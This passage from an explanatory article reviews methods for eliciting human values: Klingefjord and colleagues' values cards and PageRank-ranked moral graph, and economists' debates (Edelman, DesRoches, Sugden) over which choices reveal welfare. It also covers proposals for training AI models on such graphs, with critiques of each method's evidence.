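Klingefjord and colleagues also meant the survey to measure legitimacy, which is whether people accept a process and its results as fair. But they say they didn't ask whether participants thought the right people had been consulted, or what participants would think of a model that followed the results. People can also accept a process as fair when it records their criteria badly, just as an election can be fair without revealing why people voted as they did.

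### Criticism and later work

The team announced the paper online in *New paper on aligning AI with human values* and invited criticism. One reader's biggest question was whether they had data on what happens when the process changes in sensible ways, such as using a different language model, dropping the question about role models, or having people write their own cards. Without testing such variations, it is unclear which parts of the interview matter.

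The same reader thought the format chosen for values mainly determines how much people spell out rather than leave to a language model's common sense. "Religious Adherence" leaves nearly everything to the model, while a card about noticing who would be hurt would leave much less.

The researchers also reported no independent check of whether the chatbot had separated ends from means, and no repeat interviews. Inviting 50 participants back for a second interview would have been fairly cheap. If a participant's two cards had little in common, their approval of both would not be reassuring.

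Klingefjord and colleagues recruited only Americans because of the cost, and say they don't know how well the interview would work in countries such as China or the United Arab Emirates. They also worry that some people won't be willing to spend 15 minutes on it. The Meaning Alignment Institute planned a larger run, with 100 questions instead of three and participants from around the world. As of late 2026, however, no one, including the original team, appears to have published a replication of the elicitation results.

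Two later projects used checks that a replication could borrow. In *AI and My Values* (2026), 20 people reviewed what an AI had inferred about their values from casual conversations. They compared pairs of charts without knowing where each had come from, and in some pairs one chart showed the opposite of the other. People who would accept any plausible description of themselves should do no better than chance at choosing the correct chart. Because a reversed profile is fairly easy to reject, a replication should also include cards that are only slightly wrong.

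The other check is prediction. In *Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025), people play role-playing games with moral dilemmas, and a language model helps write a moral profile of each player. The researchers then judge the profiles by how accurately they predict the players' responses to new dilemmas.

Even a simple version of this would have caught the problem with "Religious Adherence". Suppose a Muslim user asks ChatGPT for help praying more regularly. Someone reading the card would predict that the participant would want ChatGPT to encourage the user, but she had already told the chatbot that she wouldn't.

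## Uses in design, economics and AI

Designers could use records like Hannah's card to check their products, economists to judge whether people's choices benefit them, and AI developers to decide how a model should behave. Most of these uses are still proposals. The main exception is the moral graph, a network of values cards linked by participants' judgements that one is wiser than another in a given context.

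### Checking a product against a card

Designers can use someone's card much as the stranger does when planning a party from it. They can go through the card line by line and ask whether a person who looks for each thing on it could find it with their product. Hannah had a map open on her phone when she chose the restaurant, and the team behind the map could try this with her card.

| What Hannah looks for | What the map shows her | What the team could try |
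|---|---|---|
| Places where he can be angry without being overheard | Star ratings and photos of the food | Photos of the room, or a plan of the tables |
| Meeting points where they're on equal terms | Only restaurants, if she searches for restaurants | A search by occasion that also suggests walks and parks |
| Chances for him to step away and come back | Nothing | Outdoor space near each place |

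In this invented case, the map does well on Hannah's instrumental criteria, such as opening hours and price. But it doesn't help with anything on her card, so she could choose the corner table only because she already knew about it.

The company's usage figures wouldn't reveal this, because they would look the same if Hannah had given up on apologising and booked the tapas bar. Edelman points out that engagement metrics are just revealed preferences added together. Edelman and colleagues describe how a wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement metric in a recommender system, then daily active users for the company, then quarterly revenue in the market, with each step leaving out more of what the user wanted.

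The team should also check what the product draws attention to. A notice such as "Only one table left!" makes people hurry, so Hannah has less attention for whether Daniel could go outside.

The team could test whether the changes help by giving the old and new maps to people who have a difficult conversation coming up, then asking which places they rejected and why. The team would also need many more cards, because most people open a map for reasons other than planning an apology.

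### Janet's job

Economists often treat revealed preferences as a measure of what benefits people, although Paul Samuelson, who introduced the idea in a 1938 paper, warned there that it had nothing to do with welfare. Edelman proposes that economists count only meaningful choices, which he defines as those driven by the person's CAPs.

Janet, who took the job at Soulcrushingjobs.com to feed her children, also says she would otherwise feel crushing guilt and might lose her children. Edelman would count her choice if taking responsibility for her family guided her search, but not if she was desperately looking for any job that would feed them. In that case, he says, she really prefers a better situation, where she could choose by her values. His rule is meant to stop rewarding companies that profit by limiting people's options, for example by making a social media account necessary for finding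 work.

The obvious objection is that Janet cherishes feeding her children, so feeding them isn't an outside pressure that keeps her from living by her values, as a boss's whim might be.

Few choices could show what a woman cares about more clearly than putting up with a dreadful job for her children. Edelman could rightly reply that the wage the woman looked for in a job is only a means, whereas she cares about her children for their own sake. But the choice is no less expressive of her values, because she puts up with the job for them.

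Edelman uses the same test to decide whether a choice expresses what someone values and whether it shows that her options were good. These don't always go together. A father who runs into a burning house to save his daughter is acting on what he values most, but his choice doesn't show that he had good options. Similarly, Janet's choice can be deeply meaningful without showing that Soulcrushingjobs.com is good.

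Leaving out choices like hers also loses information. Suppose 100 people work at the company, 80 because they need the rent and 20 because they find the work worthwhile. Ordinary revealed preference counts 100 choices in the company's favour, and Edelman's method counts 20. Then a rival opens next door, offering equally dull work for twice the pay, and the 80 move there. They are clearly better off, but Edelman's method again doesn't count their choices, because they moved for the money. Poor people probably have to make more choices of this kind, so the measure would contain the least information about those who most need help.

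Edelman also suggests recovering some of it by asking a person whose choice isn't meaningful whether she wishes her situation had been different. The question is worth asking about meaningful choices too, since the father would certainly say yes. But Edelman isn't sure how to include the answers in a measure of welfare.

### Joe's lunch

Behavioural economists have tried to solve a similar problem by looking for "true" preferences that people's choices don't always reveal. Their standard example is a cafeteria customer choosing between cake and fruit. If the cafeteria displays the cake prominently, he's more likely to take it, and he may regret it later.

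In *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics*, DesRoches proposes judging such choices by values-based preferences, which are grounded in a stable value commitment. Joe is committed to his health if he feels positively about it, thinks on reflection that he has good reasons to pursue it, and doesn't reconsider it at every meal. He then adopts a plan for how to eat over time, and his choices express values-based preferences when he follows it.

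Eating cake isn't always a mistake on this account. Joe's plan may include some cake, he may have stopped caring about his health after thinking it over, or he may have a good reason to deviate from the plan at a wedding. DesRoches adapts a test from the philosopher David Gauthier to decide when a craving is strong enough to justify a deviation. The test is whether Joe would be willing to give in to every craving of that strength.

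Suppose Joe chooses between cake and fruit 100 times. Whenever the cake is in front of him, he wants cake this once and fruit on the other 99 occasions. If he always gives in, he eats 100 slices of cake. But even with the cake in front of him, he would rather have 100 pieces of fruit than 100 slices of cake, so always giving in leaves him worse off by his own standards.

This is better than siding with the Joe who regrets the cake, because the Joe who is tempted by it agrees about the overall pattern. But it only rules out giving in every time. If Joe thinks 90 pieces of fruit and 10 slices of cake would be ideal, he can't work out from his commitment to health whether to have cake today. DesRoches accepts that an economist who knew Joe's values would still have to decide whether to steer him towards the fruit at any particular lunch.

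Edelman's and DesRoches's tests can classify the same choice differently. Janet is surely committed to her children, and her job is part of a plan to keep them fed. By DesRoches's definition, taking the job would seem to express a values-based preference, even if Edelman wouldn't count it. However, DesRoches developed his account for problems of self-control, and Janet's problem is a lack of money.

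### Is there a correct way to pay attention?

Sugden (2015), in *Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent*, doubts that there are true preferences to find. He discusses a study in which people chose a snack to receive a week later. Those who were hungry when they chose were more likely to pick something unhealthy but filling, although being hungry that day had no bearing on how hungry they would be when it arrived. Sugden attributes this to hunger drawing attention to the ways a Mars bar is better than an apple.

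To call the hungry person's choice a mistake, an economist would have to say how much attention each attribute should have received. Equal attention isn't a neutral standard, because its result depends on how you divide up the attributes. Suppose the Mars bar is better for energy and taste, and the apple is better for refreshment and health. They tie, but if you count slimness separately from health, the apple wins three to two. Defining the correct amount of attention as whatever leads to the person's true preference would be circular.

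Sugden also argues that true preferences don't help explain choices. He examines an economic model of someone choosing between an Austrian wine at $10 and a French one at $20. In his version, the person rates the Austrian wine 6 out of 10 and the French one 9. The French wine is 1.5 times as good but twice as expensive, so price stands out and favours the Austrian wine. In a restaurant that charges $30 more for each, the French wine is still 1.5 times as good but only 1.25 times as expensive. Quality now stands out, which favours the French wine. The model can predict the direction of this shift from the prices and ratings alone, whichever wine the person "truly" prefers.

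Edelman's approach avoids part of this criticism because he doesn't look for a ranking that holds in every context. He asks people what they consider worth attending to, so the standard comes from them. But people can have more CAPs than they can attend to at once. The breakfast shopper values both delight in food and how his body feels afterwards. Hunger might draw his attention to the first, and a glance in the mirror to the second. Both choices would be meaningful, and Edelman's test wouldn't show which was better for him.

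Sugden prefers to assess people's opportunities rather than how well their preferences are satisfied. This suits Janet's case because we don't need to know her values to see that she has too few ways to feed her children.

### The charge of paternalism

If people know best how to live their own lives, an economist who disregards some of their choices seems paternalistic. Edelman replies that people do know best, but that their choices don't settle what they value. DesRoches adds that promoting people's actual choices isn't neutral either, since someone might choose an endless supply of addictive drugs. He also separates the question of what Joe values from whether anyone should influence what Joe eats.

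These are good replies to the worry that economists would impose their own values. But someone still has to decide whether a given choice was meaningful. Janet might be proud of supporting her family and resent being told that her choice doesn't count. One safeguard would be to let her see and overrule the economist's classification of her choice. Another would be to publish the ordinary count beside the new one, so that every choice is still counted.

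### Which card is wiser?

An AI developer who has collected values cards needs to know which ones a model should follow in which situations. Klingefjord and colleagues built the moral graph for this because they think voting on the cards would favour common values over wiser ones that fewer people have learned.

In their definition, someone considers card A wiser than card B in a context if she no longer needs B there once she has learned to choose by A. This might be because A clarifies what was really important about B, or because it balances B against something else that matters.

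Participants would find it hard to apply this definition to two lists of attentional policies, so GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one card to another. Participants were asked whether the person in the story had become wiser, and answered yes, no or not sure. If a majority said yes, the researchers linked the two cards for that context.

In one story, a parent moved from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity". The parent had wanted to instil discipline to give the child a sense of achievement, and came to see that curiosity could do this better. Participants agreed that the parent had become wiser. They didn't rank "Igniting Curiosity" against a value about a healthy family environment. The researchers' explanation is that a parent who moved between those two would be turning to a different good.

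The weakness of this method is that each story is written to favor one answer. The researchers told GPT-4 to make the changes look like plausible gains in wisdom, and they acknowledge that they don't know how easily a convincing story could sway people. They could easily test this by adding the opposite story, in which a parent who relied on curiosity learns that her son also needs discipline to finish anything, and showing each version to different participants. If most people approved of both, their answers would depend more on GPT-4's storytelling than on which card was wiser.

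### Ranking the cards

Klingefjord and colleagues find the best cards for each context using PageRank, an algorithm originally developed to rank web pages. A card's score rises when it is judged wiser than another card, and rises more if that other card has a high score.

Suppose 30 participants judge "Igniting Curiosity" wiser than "Inspiring Discipline", and 20 judge an invented card, "Finding the Obstacle", wiser than "Igniting Curiosity". An arrow runs from each card to the wiser one, and an imaginary walker moves around the resulting graph. At each step, he follows an arrow with probability 0.85, a common setting, and otherwise jumps to a random card. If a card has no outgoing arrow, he always jumps. A card's score is the share of his time he spends on it.

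Let k be the share that each card gets from random jumps. Then

Discipline = k

Curiosity = k + 0.85 × Discipline = 1.85k

Obstacle = k + 0.85 × Curiosity ≈ 2.57k

The scores add up to 1, so k is about 0.184.

| Card | Votes as the wiser card | PageRank score |
|---|---|---|
| Inspiring Discipline | 0 | 0.18 |
| Igniting Curiosity | 30 | 0.34 |
| Finding the Obstacle | 20 | 0.47 |

"Igniting Curiosity" has more votes, but "Finding the Obstacle" comes first because it also benefits indirectly from the 30 votes for curiosity over discipline. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this ranking method to filling a job by asking everyone to recommend the best person they know, then following the chain of recommendations.

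But the 30 participants may never have seen "Finding the Obstacle", and might not have thought it wiser than "Inspiring Discipline". The method assumes that if B is wiser than A, and C is wiser than B, then C is wiser than A. Klingefjord and colleagues say this seems to hold for at least one step but needs more research.

### What the graph showed

The trial with 500 Americans produced a graph of 85 values joined by 100 edges. The researchers found only one small cycle, in which following the edges leads back to the starting card, and they ignored its edges when ranking the cards. So few cycles would be good evidence of agreement if participants had judged stories in both directions, but a cycle had little chance to form if they mostly saw each change in one direction.

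The graph is also sparse. Its 100 edges cover less than 3% of the 3,570 possible pairs of 85 cards. Many of those pairs would make no sense to compare, but the average card has only about 2.4 edges, so adding or removing one could change its rank considerably.

To test whether people thought the result was fair, the researchers showed participants their own card with two neighbours, one that others had judged wiser and one less wise, and asked whether the card had ended up in a fair position. 89% agreed that it had. Elsewhere, the paper reports the same figure as the share of participants who thought the whole graph was fair, and as the share of those with a less wise card who put the winning card ahead of their own. These are much stronger claims, because someone can accept her card's place between two neighbours without having an opinion about the other 82 cards.

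Klingefjord and colleagues also tested whether the process would bring out expert knowledge without anyone choosing the experts. For the abortion question, they counted women who had had or considered an abortion as experts. These women most often produced the card "Informed Autonomy". As the researchers added edges from more participants, the card rose to the top of the PageRank results but fell slightly in a ranking by direct votes.

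This result is encouraging, but it concerns a single card, and most of these women produced other cards. The participant who received the "Religious Adherence" card would presumably count as an expert too, given her story from college. Her card ended up below "Faith-anchored personal growth", which has ChatGPT consider the user's own relationship with their faith and conscience. To show that people with relevant experience tend to produce higher-placed cards, the researchers would need to compare the positions of all these women's cards with those of cards from people without that experience.

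### Preferences, text and structure

Edelman and colleagues (2025) argue for full-stack alignment, which means simultaneously aligning AI systems and the institutions around them with what people value. An assistant that does exactly what a company wants can still harm people if the company profits from keeping them hooked. Edelman and colleagues argue that neither preferences nor free text represents values well enough for this, and propose "thick models of value", which impose some structure on what counts as a value and how values relate. The moral graph is one of their main examples.

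One objection to using preferences is that a ranking doesn't show why someone holds it. Putting career before family looks the same whether it comes from ambition or social pressure. An objection to free text is that it can be interpreted in too many ways. If a student asks a model for the answers to a take-home exam, an instruction to "be helpful" could mean giving the answers, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining the ideas without giving the answers.

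They are right that it helps to record contexts, reasons and links between values, and they warn that systems based on free text can mistake their own suggestions for the user's values. But the entries on a values card are also free text, and a model still has to interpret them. Under "Igniting Curiosity", ChatGPT should attend to moments when "the user's eyes light up with interest", which it can't see in a text conversation. The chatbot that wrote "Religious Adherence" also mistook its own suggestions for the user's values, even though it was filling in a structured card.

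Their proposals go beyond chatbots. An assistant could ask a user who wants to live healthily whether she cares about vitality and joy or about her test results. An AI "market intermediary" could negotiate for thousands of customers and pay a gym according to how much it improved their lives, instead of through membership fees. A gym paid this way might try to recruit people who were about to get healthier anyway, and the paper leaves open how to measure such benefits without companies gaming the measure. The paper describes thick models of value as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

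### Training a model on the graph

Klingefjord and colleagues built a demonstration in which they prompted GPT-4 to identify the context at each point in a conversation, find a suitable card in the graph and use the card's attentional policies to write a reply. One of the researchers played a parent whose son didn't want to take his Ritalin. The demonstration shows that a model can use the cards without further training, but a single conversation with one of the method's inventors isn't enough evidence that the cards improve its replies.

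They also describe two ways to train a model on the graph. In one, people or another model would rate answers by how well they follow the best card for the context. In the other, a reward model, which scores answers during training, would learn to prefer answers based on wiser cards.

In *Wise AI*, Klingefjord planned to fine-tune an open model and have crowd workers evaluate it within four to six months. His final report on the grant gives no results. The 2024 paper said the team was already training a model on a larger graph and would soon know whether users preferred it. The 2025 paper reports no such evaluation and still lists as an open question whether values elicited this way can reliably guide AI agents in ways users would endorse.

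An evaluation should compare the trained model with more than an untrained one, because almost any sensible cards might improve the answers. The researchers could train a second model on the same cards with every arrow reversed, so that it prefers the cards participants judged less wise. If users liked both models equally, the cards might still be useful, but the judgements about wisdom would have added nothing.
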